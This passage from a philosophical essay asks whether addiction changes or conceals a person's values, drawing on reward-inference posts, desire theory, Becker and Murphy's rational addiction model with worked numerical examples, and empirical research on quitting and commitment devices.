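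Now suppose he starts with the same 0.2 for heroin, but knows that heroin produces pleasure with probability 0.95 whether he values it or not. He takes it and feels pleasure:

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2

He has learned nothing from the pleasure. If each climb is an independent test, a second enjoyable one would raise the figure for climbing from 0.69 to about 0.95, but the figure for heroin would still be 0.2 after a hundred enjoyable doses.

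This leaves his earlier belief unchanged, so it doesn't show that he doesn't value heroin. If he already had good reason to think that he valued being high, he still has it. The result also depends on the drug being equally likely to please him whether or not he values heroin. If the probability were 0.95 for someone who values heroin and 0.6 for someone who doesn't, one enjoyable dose would raise the probability that he values it from 0.2 to 0.28. He would still learn much less from the dose than he did from the climb.

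The gay man can reach the wrong conclusion with the same arithmetic. Suppose he believes, as his neighbours do, that his attraction is an illness that would make sex with men pleasurable whatever he valued. He would use 0.95 for both probabilities, as the heroin user did, and would learn nothing about his values from his pleasure. His calculation would be correct, so any mistake must be in his belief about the cause. But Wentworth and Lorell can't easily correct that belief, because in the escamoles example they treat a built-in aversion to insects as something other than a value, and sexual attraction seems to be largely built in as well. They would need to explain why they treat built-in disgust as noise but not built-in attraction.

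### Brief rushes and lasting changes

The repair works well for a brief rush. A patient on morphine after an operation may feel wonderful for an hour, and nobody thinks her values have changed. But addiction outlasts the rush. When something physiological, such as ageing or pregnancy, alters a person's rewards over a long period, Wentworth and Lorell count it as a change in the person's values.

They judge whether a person's values have changed by compression, meaning how simply a set of values accounts for the rewards the person has received. If one consistent set accounts for the whole history, the values stayed the same, and only the person's beliefs about them may have changed. If the history divides into an earlier and a later period, each consistent in itself, the values changed. A reader of the post gave the example of rats that find salt unpleasant at first but rewarding once they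 are deprived of it. The reader preferred to say that the rats valued a stable body all along. A reply accepted this, provided that a single constant value is the simpler description.

The heroin user's history could fit either pattern. If he takes heroin mainly to escape withdrawal, he may have valued feeling normal all along, like the rats, and only the means have changed. If thoughts of heroin have excited him for years while his old pleasures faded, two sets of values describe his history rather well. The television comparison favours a third answer, that the signal is faulty, since a screen that has been half blue for years is still broken. But pregnancy also alters reward in a known physical way, and Wentworth and Lorell don't treat a new mother's changed feelings as a fault. Their posts give no rule for choosing which comparison fits addiction.

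By 2025 Wentworth seems to have decided that addiction changes values. In the comment where he called heroin a way to overwrite values, he also discussed ideas that other people instil so deeply that the ideas themselves come to trigger longing, and he compared these ideas to heroin. He wrote that people typically want to avoid such a change beforehand, but afterwards they have, from their own point of view, "no particular reason to undo it".

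This is consistent with the rest of his view. Another commenter had described a 12-year-old girl who adores a style of dress she copied from older teenagers. Wentworth replied that the style is one of her values if it excites her in itself, wherever she got it, but not if what she feels is mostly a yearning to be liked. If the source of her excitement doesn't matter, it is hard to see why the source of an addict's attraction to heroin should.

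Still, the answer does not distinguish the two men, and it fits the commenter's heroin user badly. He hates his habit, so from his own perspective he has a reason to undo the change, though whether anyone else should undo it is a separate question. Wentworth could reply that the drug has overwritten only some of the user's values, and that he hates the habit because of the values that remain. That seems right for many people in treatment, who still care about their families and their work. Wentworth could also dismiss the wish to quit as more goodness, absorbed from other people like the gay man's shame, but he would then need a way to tell a person's own wish to stop from a borrowed one.

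### Who decides that the drug is an intruder

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain produces motivation, objected to the drug-rush argument in the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. He pointed out that some people think of a drug as something awesome that they like, not as something hacking their reward system. The drug may act on their brains in the same way as it does on the brains of people who call it an intruder.

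Byrnes explains the difference by separating how a person feels about heroin from how they feel about the thought of "myself pursuing heroin". Usually the two feelings agree. When heroin seems good but pursuing it seems bad, the person experiences an unwelcome urge. When pursuing it also seems good, the person thinks "I want this" and starts planning how to get more, so the difference affects behaviour as well as words. On this account, people come to think of the desire as coming from outside because they dislike the idea of themselves taking the drug, perhaps for social reasons, and not because they first discover that a signal is unreliable.

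He gives the example of an allergy pill that makes someone more and more tired. At first the tiredness is just a side effect, but eventually the person thinks, "To hell with work and New Year's resolutions, I'm going to sleep." The pill still affects them as much as ever, but at some point they stopped treating the tiredness as interference and adopted the urge to sleep as what they wanted, at least for the moment.

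The reply to Byrnes was that all this is mostly compatible with the post. People interpret their rewards using a model of the world that includes themselves. If heroin and "me pursuing heroin" bring different rewards, people will estimate a different value for each. This reasonably explains how the two attitudes can coexist, but not why the bad feeling about oneself should count as evidence and the good feeling about heroin as noise. Suppose the thought of men attracts the gay man, but the thought of himself with a man disgusts him. He may then believe that the attraction isn't one of his values. If believing this were enough to make it true, his society could remove one of his values just by making him ashamed.

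Wentworth and Lorell could insist that whether a signal is corrupted doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, but they would then need a test that doesn't rely on the person's attitude. One commenter suggested that the brain learns early in life to recognise which things can be human values and which changes of value are permissible. Under this proposal, it is permissible to acquire sexual desire at puberty but not to acquire a heroin addiction. This probably classifies the two men correctly, since gay men acquire sexual desire at puberty too. But a gay boy who grows up among people who condemn homosexuality might learn to see his desire as impermissible, and the commenter gave no standard by which he would be wrong.

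### Genuine attraction and the disposition to act

Another approach is to be stricter about what counts as a desire. Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, defends the theory that a person's life goes better to the extent that they get what they desire. The theory is about welfare, not values, but it has a similar problem with drugs, which Derek Parfit raised in 1984. Parfit imagines giving someone an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful. The person will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would become very painful if unmet for an hour, but Parfit supplies plenty of the drug. The person satisfies a strong desire every day for life, yet Parfit doesn't seem to have done them any good.

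Heathwood answers that "desire" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, people desire something if they are disposed to try to get it, so they want to do whatever they do voluntarily. In the other sense, they desire something if they are genuinely attracted to it and view it with some enthusiasm or pleasure. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longs for a walk in the country after a morning's work but goes with a sinking heart to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. Gosling wanted the visit more in the behavioural sense, though only the walk attracted him.

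Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. He reads Parfit's case as one where the person takes the drug each morning without gusto. That makes the person like Warren Quinn's imaginary man who turns on every radio he sees, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for doing so. Neither gains anything by getting what he is disposed to pursue.

If the person does find the drug or its effects appealing, Heathwood accepts that the addiction benefits them, even if they wish they didn't have it. This conclusion is less troubling than it sounds, because Parfit's example leaves out the illness, the rising doses and the worry about supply. Heathwood thinks giving someone such a drug would be more like introducing them to a new hobby.

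Heathwood imagines a recovering heroin user who has come to enjoy the ritual of preparing and injecting the drug. The man relapses but feels no effect from the drug. He gains a little from the ritual, but he doesn't get the high he wanted and is unhappy that he gave in, so he probably loses overall. A user who does get the high gains more, and Heathwood would weigh that gain against everything else that attracts or repels him over the rest of his life. This user's enjoyment is real and his own, but what he loses as a result may far outweigh it.

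Heathwood and Wentworth may disagree about someone who craves heroin but no longer enjoys it. Heathwood thinks that a person who is genuinely attracted to something takes pleasure in it when they believe they have it, though he doesn't rest his argument on this. By that standard, a user who craves the drug for hours and then gets no pleasure from it wasn't genuinely attracted to what he got. By Wentworth's 2025 test, the hours of longing would be enough to make heroin one of the user's values.

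A definition of values based on genuine attraction would have trouble with people who resist temptation. Heathwood describes a smoker who craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month but refuses them because he knows they cause cancer. Not smoking holds no real appeal for him, so Heathwood plausibly judges that he had a bad month. But the definition would also imply that he valued cigarettes all month and didn't value his health, which is much less plausible. A defender could answer that the thought of cancer repels him. That may be true on days when he pictures it, but he still refuses cigarettes on days when he doesn't.

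### Motivation stronger than desire

The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder propose in *In Praise of Desire* (2014) that to desire something for its own sake is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward. They think neither pleasure nor a push to act is essential to desire. On their account, treating something as a reward means that getting it triggers a certain kind of learning. Jeremy Pober explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) that in this learning, the system continually compares the reward a person receives with the reward it predicted, and the difference is an error signal that adjusts later predictions.

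Suppose the system predicts a reward of 5 from a new food and the food delivers 8. The error is +3, and if the system corrects itself fully, it predicts 8 next time. The food delivers 8 again, so the error is zero and learning stops. An addictive drug is thought to keep the learning going by raising dopamine directly. This is better established for cocaine than for heroin. Suppose the drug always produces an error signal of +3, whatever reward it delivers. The prediction then climbs from 8 to 11, 14 and 17, while the actual reward stays at 8.

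Arpaly and Schroeder equate the desire with the reward received, and hold that addiction inflates only the predicted reward. In these invented numbers, the user desires the drug at 8 but pursues it as if he desired it at 17. In *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation* (2016), Robert Noggle summarizes Schroeder's view as saying that the person's motivation to take the drug is stronger than the desire to take it. But the account depends on interpreting dopamine as a learning signal, and Robinson and Berridge, whose evidence it uses, interpret dopamine differently.

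Arpaly and Schroeder's reason for separating the two comes from ethics. They ask how people would judge someone who left small children in a freezing car overnight to watch a football match, compared with someone who did it to take cocaine. Most people judge the cocaine user a little less harshly. But Arpaly and Schroeder hold that blame depends on a person's desires, and if the cocaine user's desire is as strong as his behaviour suggests, he cares more about cocaine than about his children. They argue that the desire is weaker than it looks, partly because habit drives much of the behaviour, and partly because rewards that fall short of what was predicted cause cravings out of proportion to the desire.

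A reviewer of *In Praise of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds neither reason convincing. People can often stop a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction doesn't weaken it much, and nobody excuses cruelty because it has become a habit. Any strong desire takes up more and more attention while it goes unmet, so the cravings may just show that the desire is very strong. I don't think the learning story alone answers this objection to Arpaly and Schroeder, since it explains how the pull could outgrow the reward but not why the pull isn't a desire.

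Pober accepts the learning story but draws the opposite conclusion. He describes Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them to avoid upsetting her host, and loves them. If desire depended on how her reward system responds when she gets the food, Marge would seem to have desired frog legs even while the thought of them disgusted her. Pober instead identifies desire with the prediction. On his view, addiction strengthens the desire itself, so 17 is the right figure.

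Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between Compulsion and Choice*, also call the craving a desire, one that "takes on a life of its own". Holton compares it with wanting a clever device for peeling garlic. Someone who learns that the device doesn't work stops wanting it, but a person with addiction may keep wanting a drug that no longer gives pleasure.

These philosophers largely agree that addiction makes people pursue a drug more strongly than its rewards would explain, but they disagree about which part to call desire, and that choice affects how we define values. Wentworth's 2025 test measures longing in advance, which is closer to the predicted reward. The person in the 2024 escamoles example starts from how the food tasted, which is closer to the reward received. Polaris Koi, in *Review of In Praise of Desire*, notes that Arpaly and Schroeder can explain how someone takes a drug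 while valuing it less than sobriety. Their view also distinguishes the gay man from the person with an addiction without relying on anyone's approval, as long as his pursuit of men isn't out of proportion to the reward he gets. But Koi objects that the reward system can't separate authentic desires from inauthentic ones, and a drug can deliver real reward.

That matters for anyone who still enjoys the drug, as many drinkers with alcohol use disorder do. On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, such a person really desires the drug, and only the excess motivation doesn't count. If the drug delivers 8 and he would rate an evening with his children at 12 by the same measure, he desires the evening more, even while he pursues the drug at 17. If the drug delivers 15, he desires the drug more. Heathwood would compare how strongly each attracts him, without subtracting any attraction the drug had added.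 The man may not be able to tell whether the drug delivers 8 or 15, because how much he looks forward to it reflects the inflated prediction as well as the pleasure.

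## The view that choices reveal values

An economist might advise this man to judge what he values by how he spends his evenings rather than by estimating how good the drug is. Under this approach, called revealed preference, he preferred the drug if he took it when he could have been with his children. Paul Samuelson introduced the approach in 1938 so that economists could study consumers without measuring their satisfaction. The inference holds only if the rejected option was available and affordable. Economists can judge the strength of the preference by what the person gives up.

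The view that choices reveal values is attractive because people say flattering things about themselves and often believe them. If a man says he values his health above everything but has never given up anything for it, he is probably wrong about himself, and his choices are better evidence of his values than what he says.

Choices can reveal values only if they are consistent. A heroin user who goes to a clinic on Monday morning and buys heroin on Monday night seems to have ranked sobriety above heroin and heroin above sobriety. An economist can remove the contradiction by treating heroin in the evening, when withdrawal is starting, as a different good from heroin in the morning. But then each choice only shows what the user preferred at that hour, and most people use "value" to mean something more lasting.

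Choices also depend on what else is on offer. If the gay man lives where sex between men leads to prison, he may marry a woman and never have sex with a man. This shows that he prefers marriage and safety to sex with men and a prison sentence. Any sensible economist would agree that it doesn't show he would prefer the marriage if both were safe.

### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) try to explain a user's whole history with a single set of tastes. They argue that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan by someone who looks ahead. The person's tastes stay the same, but their stock of past use grows when they use and wears off when they don't.

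The stock of past use makes the person worse off overall, through poorer health, lower earnings and tolerance, but it also makes using now more attractive compared with not using. Becker and Murphy call a person addicted to something if using more of it today leads them to use more of it later. For someone who looks ahead, this happens only when the extra attraction outweighs the extra future harm, which Becker and Murphy treat as part of the drug's full price.

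By this definition, people can be addicted to work, music, religion and other people. An addiction is harmful if past consumption lowers later well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. A gay man's relationship could easily count as an addiction, because time spent with his partner makes him want more of it. If his neighbours find out and he loses his job, it could count as a harmful one. The definition doesn't distinguish harm caused by the thing itself from harm caused by other people's hostility to it.

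A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fixed tastes can produce rising use. Let *c* be the amount a person uses in one period and *S* the stock of past use. The person's utility in that period, after subtracting the price of the drug, is:

c − c²/2 + 0.4cS − 0.15S²

The first two terms mean that some use is pleasant but each extra unit adds less pleasure. The third makes use more rewarding when the stock is high, and the fourth is the harm from the stock. Half the stock S wears off each period and current use c adds to it, so next period's stock is 0.5S + c.

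For someone who considers only the current period, the best choice is c = 1 + 0.4S, where c is the amount used and S is the stock left by past use. With no past use, the best choice is 1 unit. This leaves a stock of 1, so the best choice in the next period is 1.4 units, and use keeps rising.

| Period | Stock at the start | Amount used | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
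| 4 | 2.71 | 2.08 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 6.86 | 3.74 | −0.05 |
| Eventually | 10 | 5 | −2.5 |

The person's utility rises until the fourth period and does not fall below 0, the utility of someone who never started, until the twelfth. In the end the person uses 5 units a period and has a utility of −2.5.

If the person stops at that point, with a stock of 10, utility falls to −15 in the first period, then recovers to −3.75 in the next and about −0.94 in the one after. The total eventually approaches about −20. Continued use gives −2.5 per period, which adds up to −20 over eight periods, so quitting breaks even after about eight periods. Someone who considers only the current period will never quit, because −2.5 is better than −15.

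Becker and Murphy's user would weigh the later periods too. Constant use of *c* leads to a stock of 2c, so utility is c − 0.3c², which peaks at 0.83 when he uses about 1.67 units. If this user doesn't discount the future, he settles at that level. If he began with a stock of 10, he would cut down to about 2.8 units at once. His utility in the first period would be −5, compared with −2.5 if he had carried on, but his total utility would be higher by the fourth period.

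So the theory doesn't imply that everyone who looks ahead abstains, or uses as much as the person in the table. People who discount the future heavily end up closer to 5 units. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality allows any rate of discounting, even ignoring the future completely, though they ask whether someone who did that should be called rational.

When past use has a stronger effect on present use than it has in this example, there can be a tipping point, with use climbing to a high level above it and falling to nothing below it. Becker and Murphy think this is why few people smoke just a little. A temporary shock can therefore have permanent effects. A teenager under pressure from friends, or a soldier in Vietnam, may build up enough stock to stay addicted after the pressure ends. The stronger effect can also explain why people end strong addictions abruptly, since a person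 who plans not to use in future has much less reason to use today.

Becker and Murphy compare people who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't, or disorganized people who say they want to be organized. In their view, such people will change once they find a way to make the long-term benefit exceed the short-term loss. A smoker may try a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and these failures are what one would expect from someone searching for an easier way to stop. The theory doesn't imply that users are happy. Many start because of a death or a divorce, and Becker and Murphy think they would be even unhappier without the drug.

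That may be true of some people, but it makes the theory hard to test against what users say about themselves. Under the theory, a smoker's smoking shows that quitting wasn't yet worth it to him, whatever he says. The theory is easier to test using prices.

### What happens when the price changes

If smokers plan ahead, news of a future price rise should make them smoke less now, because the habit will become more expensive to keep up. Smokers who look only at the present would not cut back until the price rose. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi tested this in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), using monthly data from US states that had passed a cigarette tax increase but not yet introduced it. Consumption fell before the increase took effect, which is probably the best evidence for Becker and Murphy's theory.

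The theory also implies that a permanent price rise will have more effect in the long run than at first, because lower use gradually reduces the stock. Becker and Murphy report that estimates based on their model put the long-run price elasticity of cigarettes at about 0.6, meaning that a 10% price rise would eventually cut consumption by about 6%. Most other estimates they cite are between 0.4 and 0.5.

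Smokers also reacted to information. By one estimate, the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34% eleven years later. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the worst harm was decades away for them. Heavy users seem to respond too, since even small increases in liquor taxes reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes. But deaths could have fallen because heavy drinkers cut down or because fewer people became heavy drinkers.

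All this is evidence that people with addiction respond to costs, though it is weaker evidence about what they value. A man who smokes less when cigarettes cost more is weighing cigarettes against money, but price data can't show whether he approves of how much weight he gives cigarettes.

### Foddy and Savulescu's liberal account

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu (2006) defend the user's choices without an economic model. In *Addiction and Autonomy*, they argue that heroin isn't irresistible and that the desire for it is a strong but ordinary appetite. They conclude that a sober person with a heroin addiction can validly consent to being prescribed heroin. They accept that there may be reasons to restrict drugs, but think these must be about harm and paternalism, not about users lacking free will.

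Their later paper, Foddy and Savulescu (2010), in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, has three main claims:

- Addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites.
- We do not know whether a person with an addiction values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire.
- We do not know whether such a person acts autonomously when taking the drug.

The last two claims are about ignorance. Foddy and Savulescu say that other people usually assume the heroin user doesn't value heroin most because they themselves wouldn't. They think he should get the benefit of the doubt, but they don't claim that he does value heroin most.

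The argument for this view depends on addiction being continuous with ordinary life. Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, lists heroin, alcohol, gambling, sugar, sex and the internet among the things people become addicted to. All of them involve the brain's reward system, and heroin may differ from sugar only in activating it more strongly. People with addiction may have poor self-control and act imprudently, but so do most people at times, and Savulescu doesn't consider either a disease.

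Under this account, neighbours who insist that the gay man values chastity deep down need evidence, and their disapproval isn't evidence. This protects him well, but it gives the heroin user the same protection when his family insists that he values sobriety deep down.

Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, reply that many users are dissatisfied and have repeatedly tried and failed to quit, which gives reason to doubt that they are acting autonomously. They agree with Foddy and Savulescu that autonomy shouldn't depend on what a person desires. In their view, it depends on whether the person's judgements about what is worth doing are properly connected to what moves him to act. Repeated failure to quit suggests that this connection is faulty.

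Foddy and Savulescu point out that people constantly make choices they regret, sometimes the same ones over and over, and nobody concludes that they have lost their autonomy. This is a good reply to the claim that regret proves a loss of autonomy, but a weaker defence of the claim that we don't know what users value. Someone who has entered treatment four times, making some sacrifice each time, has given others a reason to think he values sobriety. His return to the drug is a reason to think the opposite, but it doesn't cancel the first reason. The liberal account seems about right for users who say they love the drug and dislike only the trouble it brings.

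Another objection concerns the comparison with appetites. In an online discussion of the 2010 paper, the University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Kershnar imagines a disciplined Spartan who craves heroin as strongly as any user in San Francisco but never takes it. Kershnar thinks the Spartan isn't addicted, though he admits his intuition is less clear than he would like. If he's right, a strong desire isn't enough for addiction, and the user lacks the control that the Spartan has. An account based on choices would have to say that the Spartan values heroin less than the user does, even though they crave it equally.

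### Quitting, incentives and better alternatives

The strongest evidence that people with addiction make real choices is that most of them eventually stop. Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, analysed a US survey of more than 42,000 people, in which those who had ever been dependent on a drug reported when their dependence began and ended. Half of those who became dependent on cocaine were no longer dependent four years later. For marijuana this took six years, and for alcohol 16.

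The chance of stopping was about the same each year, however long a person had been dependent. For cocaine, a half-life of four years means roughly 16% of those still dependent stopped each year. Heyman infers that brain changes caused by the drug don't make quitting progressively harder. But about 5% of cocaine users still met the criteria well into their forties, and more than 15% of the drinkers still drank heavily well into their sixties.

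Most of these people didn't have treatment. Only 16% of those who were dependent at the time of the survey were receiving any, even counting self-help groups. People who quit often say they wanted to be better parents, make their own parents proud or avoid trouble with the law. Heyman thinks people make any major decision for reasons like these, but that such reasons don't end diabetes or Alzheimer's disease.

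Surveys like this can miss people who died, or whose illness or chaotic lives kept them from taking part. Heyman argues that there can't have been enough of them to change the trends much, and other large surveys have had similar results. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, cite two in which 77% and 86% of people who had once been addicted reported no problems in the previous year. They contrast this with relapse rates of 40–60% among treated patients. Clinicians mostly see the people who find it hardest to stop, and these patients more often have other psychiatric disorders.

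A change of surroundings can have a similar effect. According to *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers*, only 5% of US soldiers who had been addicted to heroin in Vietnam were still addicted in their first year home.

Small rewards work too. In contingency management, patients earn a reward each time a urine test shows they haven't used. In *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence*, Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 patients the same counselling but offered only half of them vouchers for clean tests. The voucher group stayed off cocaine for an average of 11.7 weeks in a row, and the other group for 6.0.

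This result is a problem for the view that choices reveal values. Suppose a patient kept using cocaine even as he lost his job and his marriage because of it, then stopped in exchange for vouchers. If his choices reveal his values, he values cocaine more than his marriage and vouchers more than cocaine, so he should value vouchers more than his marriage, which is implausible. A more likely explanation is that the vouchers were certain and came soon, while the damage to his marriage was gradual and easy to put off thinking about.

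Heyman interprets addiction similarly. The drug can be the best option each time a person considers only what is immediately available, but the worst when they consider the next ten years. He therefore rejects both compulsion and Becker and Murphy's rational planner as explanations, and describes addiction as ambivalent drug use. His user resembles the one in the table above, who makes the best choice every period and ends up at −2.5.

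Animals also give up drugs for other things. Heyman cites experiments in which rats offered a choice of cocaine or saccharin, a sweetener, mostly took the saccharin. The probability of switching was about 0.85, regardless of how much cocaine they had taken before. *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) describes work in which rats gave up cocaine for the chance to snuggle with another rat. In *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats press one lever for methamphetamine or another to meet a companion. The rats overwhelmingly chose the companion, including those that had shown the most signs of addiction. When the experimenters delayed the companion's arrival or added a shock, many went back to the drug.

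### Pickard's current interpretation

The philosopher Hanna Pickard's *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) is named after an experiment in which a rat alone in a cage kept pressing a lever for cocaine until it died. The book asks why the rat would do this and why people use drugs self-destructively. Qubit's Hungarian article about the book, *Élet a ketrecben* (2026), reports that about 90% of such rats died within a month. It contrasts them with the rats in Bruce Alexander's "Rat Park" of the late 1970s, which had space, toys and company, and drank far less morphine. Later attempts to repeat Alexander's result had mixed success, but the newer experiments with companions also support the view that a rat's surroundings affect its drug use.

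The isolated rat's choice shows only that it preferred cocaine to an empty cage. Qubit applies the same reasoning to people in Hungary's poorest segregated settlements, where researchers have found that residents take cheap synthetic drugs mainly to get through the day. A resident who chooses the drug may have nothing else that would help her through the next few hours. Her choice doesn't show that she values the drug above a decent job, since nobody has offered her one.

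Pickard thinks drug use in addiction is voluntary in the sense that it is flexible and directed at goals, unlike a habit that a cue sets off automatically, and people tend to take meaningful alternatives when they have them. In Overthink's interview *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, she describes working in a clinic where patients wrote contracts promising to quit. The other members of a patient's group signed the contract and added messages of support, and the patient carried it for the week. The contracts helped many patients, but not all. Pickard began to doubt that addiction was a brain disease that compels people to use, because a piece of paper seemed unlikely to cure such a disease. She still allows that brain pathology may be an important cause in some people. Others use drugs to ease distress, to harm themselves, or because they don't know who they would be without them.

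But Pickard doesn't infer that whatever people choose is good for them. She describes addiction as drug use that counts profoundly against the person's own good. How people see their own good partly determines what it is, but they can be wrong about it. An excerpt from the book, *Addiction is puzzling. Scientists are trying to understand why* (2026), discusses Keith Richards of the Rolling Stones, who said he never had a problem with drugs, only with the police. He used several drugs daily and was at times physically dependent on heroin. He thought drugs had made his life and work more intense, and he could afford pure heroin and excellent doctors. If the benefits really outweighed the harms by his own standards, Pickard would not call him addicted. But he might have been in denial, and we can't tell from his drug use alone.

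Pickard contrasts denial with the case of Jake, a patient of the physician Gabor Maté. Jake said that cocaine was his life, and that for 15 years he had cared about it more than about his loved ones. Pickard believes that these are his values, although they aren't the ones he ought to have for his own sake. Jake's choices, statements and values agree. A person in denial might make the same choices while valuing his family more than the drug. Pickard thinks one could find this out only by talking to him seriously and being willing to challenge what he says.

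### Paying to restrict one's own choices

A person who makes consistent plans has no reason to limit his future options. If a smoker has decided to quit on Monday and knows he will carry out the plan, a fine for smoking on Tuesday can't help him. Yet people do ask for such fines. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account that returned their money after six months if a urine test showed they had stopped smoking, and otherwise gave it to charity. About 11% signed up. Smokers who were offered the account, including the majority who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a comparison group, and a surprise test after a year found a similar difference.

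Signing up is itself a choice that puts money at risk, so an economist can't dismiss it as talk. It suggests that these smokers expected to make choices they didn't want to make. Pickard's patients did something similar when they signed their contracts, although they risked disappointing the group rather than losing money. The evidence is limited because nearly nine in ten smokers who were offered the account turned it down. Some may have been content to smoke, while others may have wanted to quit but expected to fail and lose their savings.

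A person's choice to restrict a desire shows that they want to stop acting on it, but not that the desire is absent from their values. A smoker's choice to restrict himself therefore doesn't establish that the later cigarette fails to reflect his real values. The gay man might likewise pay a therapist to rid him of his attraction to men, or marry a woman and move to a village where he will never meet another gay man. If choosing to block a desire showed that it wasn't among one's values, his attraction to men wouldn't be among his. He may want to stop acting on it because of what he values or because of what his neighbours would do to him.

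Craving also affects how people plan. In *Altered States*, Gary Badger and colleagues (2007) studied a small group of people with heroin addiction who were taking buprenorphine, an opioid that doctors prescribe to prevent withdrawal and craving. The patients chose between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine, sometimes just before their regular dose, when they were craving, and sometimes just after it, when they weren't. They valued the extra dose more when they were craving, even if they wouldn't receive it for five days.

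The patients seem to have projected their present state onto the future. A craving person might reasonably value an immediate dose more, because it brings more relief, but how a patient felt on the day of the choice made little difference to how much good a dose would do five days later. If they did project in this way, a single patient would give two different prices for the same future dose, an hour or so apart, and an economist would have to decide which one revealed his preference. The study was small and tested buprenorphine rather than heroin, but the problem would arise in any choice people make while craving.

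### Two ways to repair the account

Gruber and Köszegi accept that smokers look ahead, as their tax data show, but deny that smokers stick to their plans. They assume that people give the present extra weight compared with every later period, and that each later period gets the same extra weight when it arrives.

The earlier example shows what this does. Take the user with a stock of 10, for whom another period of use gives −2.5, while quitting costs 15 at once and 5 more afterwards. Suppose he always looks 12 periods ahead and counts everything after the current period at half its value. He compares three plans:

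| Plan | Now | Later, at half value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit now | −15 | −2.5 | −17.5 |
| Never quit | −2.5 | −13.75 | −16.25 |
| Quit next period | −2.5 | −10 | −12.5 |

For an addict who gives extra weight to the present, the best plan may be to use now and quit next period. When next period comes, he weighs the options the same way and puts off quitting again. If he doesn't foresee this, he may go on planning to quit for years. If he does, he has good reason to pay for something that forces him to stop. He also reacts to future prices, so the tax evidence can't distinguish him from Becker and Murphy's consistent planner.

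The two theories imply very different policies. If smokers are consistent planners, a government has reason to tax cigarettes only for the harm they do to other people. If smokers keep breaking their own plans, a tax can also help them do what they intended. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that the best tax would then be at least a dollar a pack higher.

Gruber and Köszegi judge smokers' welfare by their long-run preferences, leaving out the extra weight smokers give to the present. This is reasonable for a smoker who always intends to quit tomorrow. But it is an additional assumption, since the cigarette he smokes today is as much a choice as his plan for tomorrow. The assumption could also give the wrong answer for a gay man who plans every week to give up men and breaks the plan every weekend, because his plan would fit the model as well as the smoker's does.

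Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a different way to repair this view in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). They assume that people have stable preferences but sometimes act against them. In the "cold mode", a person weighs the options and chooses the best one. Cues such as a familiar street corner can switch the person into a "hot mode", in which he takes the drug whatever his preferences are. Past use makes this switch more likely. People know that it happens, so in the cold mode they may avoid the street corner or check into a clinic.

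On this theory, an observer should infer a person's values from their cold choices and ignore the hot ones. For example, the observer would count a visit to the clinic on Monday morning but might not count taking heroin that night. The theory also casts doubt on whether high taxes help users, because a person in the hot mode will buy the drug anyway and be poorer afterwards.

Foddy and Savulescu would presumably ask how anyone knows that the hot choice is the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel draw on neuroscience to argue that drugs interfere with the brain's forecasts of reward, so the user pursues the drug because of a false forecast. Where that is true, they have a reason to treat the gay man differently, since an attractive stranger may excite him without misleading him about how much he'd enjoy the encounter. But the evidence about dopamine is less certain for heroin than for cocaine, and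 a strict hot mode is probably too simple for either drug. Robinson and Berridge think craving distorts choices without replacing them, and a user who bargains with a dealer is still responding to prices.

Both repairs keep choices as evidence but discard some of them, using a standard that doesn't come from the choices themselves. Gruber and Köszegi rely on a view about which plans matter, and Bernheim and Rangel rely on a theory of how the brain makes mistakes.

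### Two brothers who want to quit

Suppose two brothers smoke a pack a day and both want to stop. One quits on his second attempt. The other tries every year for the rest of his life and never goes more than a month without smoking. If what people do shows what they value, the brothers seem to have ended up with opposite values about smoking.

Becker and Murphy wouldn't have to accept this. The brothers could have the same tastes but different stocks of past use. In the worked example, a brother with a stock of 6 would have a utility of −5.4 in his first period without cigarettes, compared with −15 for a brother with a stock of 10. One brother may also have lost his job in the week he tried to stop. Bernheim and Rangel could add that one works in an office and the other in a bar where customers smoke outside the door. Any of these differences could decide who succeeds, even if the brothers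 care about the same things.

The failed attempts to quit are choices too. The second brother has thrown away full packs, paid for nicotine patches and put up with several bad weeks every year. He may well have sacrificed more to avoid smoking than his brother did. A record of only the cigarettes he smoked would leave out much of the evidence of what he values.

He might still value quitting less. Perhaps he enjoys smoking more than he admits and tries to quit each year to please his wife. One way to find out would be to offer both brothers a free pill that painlessly and permanently removed the craving. If both took it gladly, they had probably agreed about smoking all along, and one had found it harder to stop. If the second brother kept finding reasons not to take it, it would be fair to suspect that he wanted to go on smoking.

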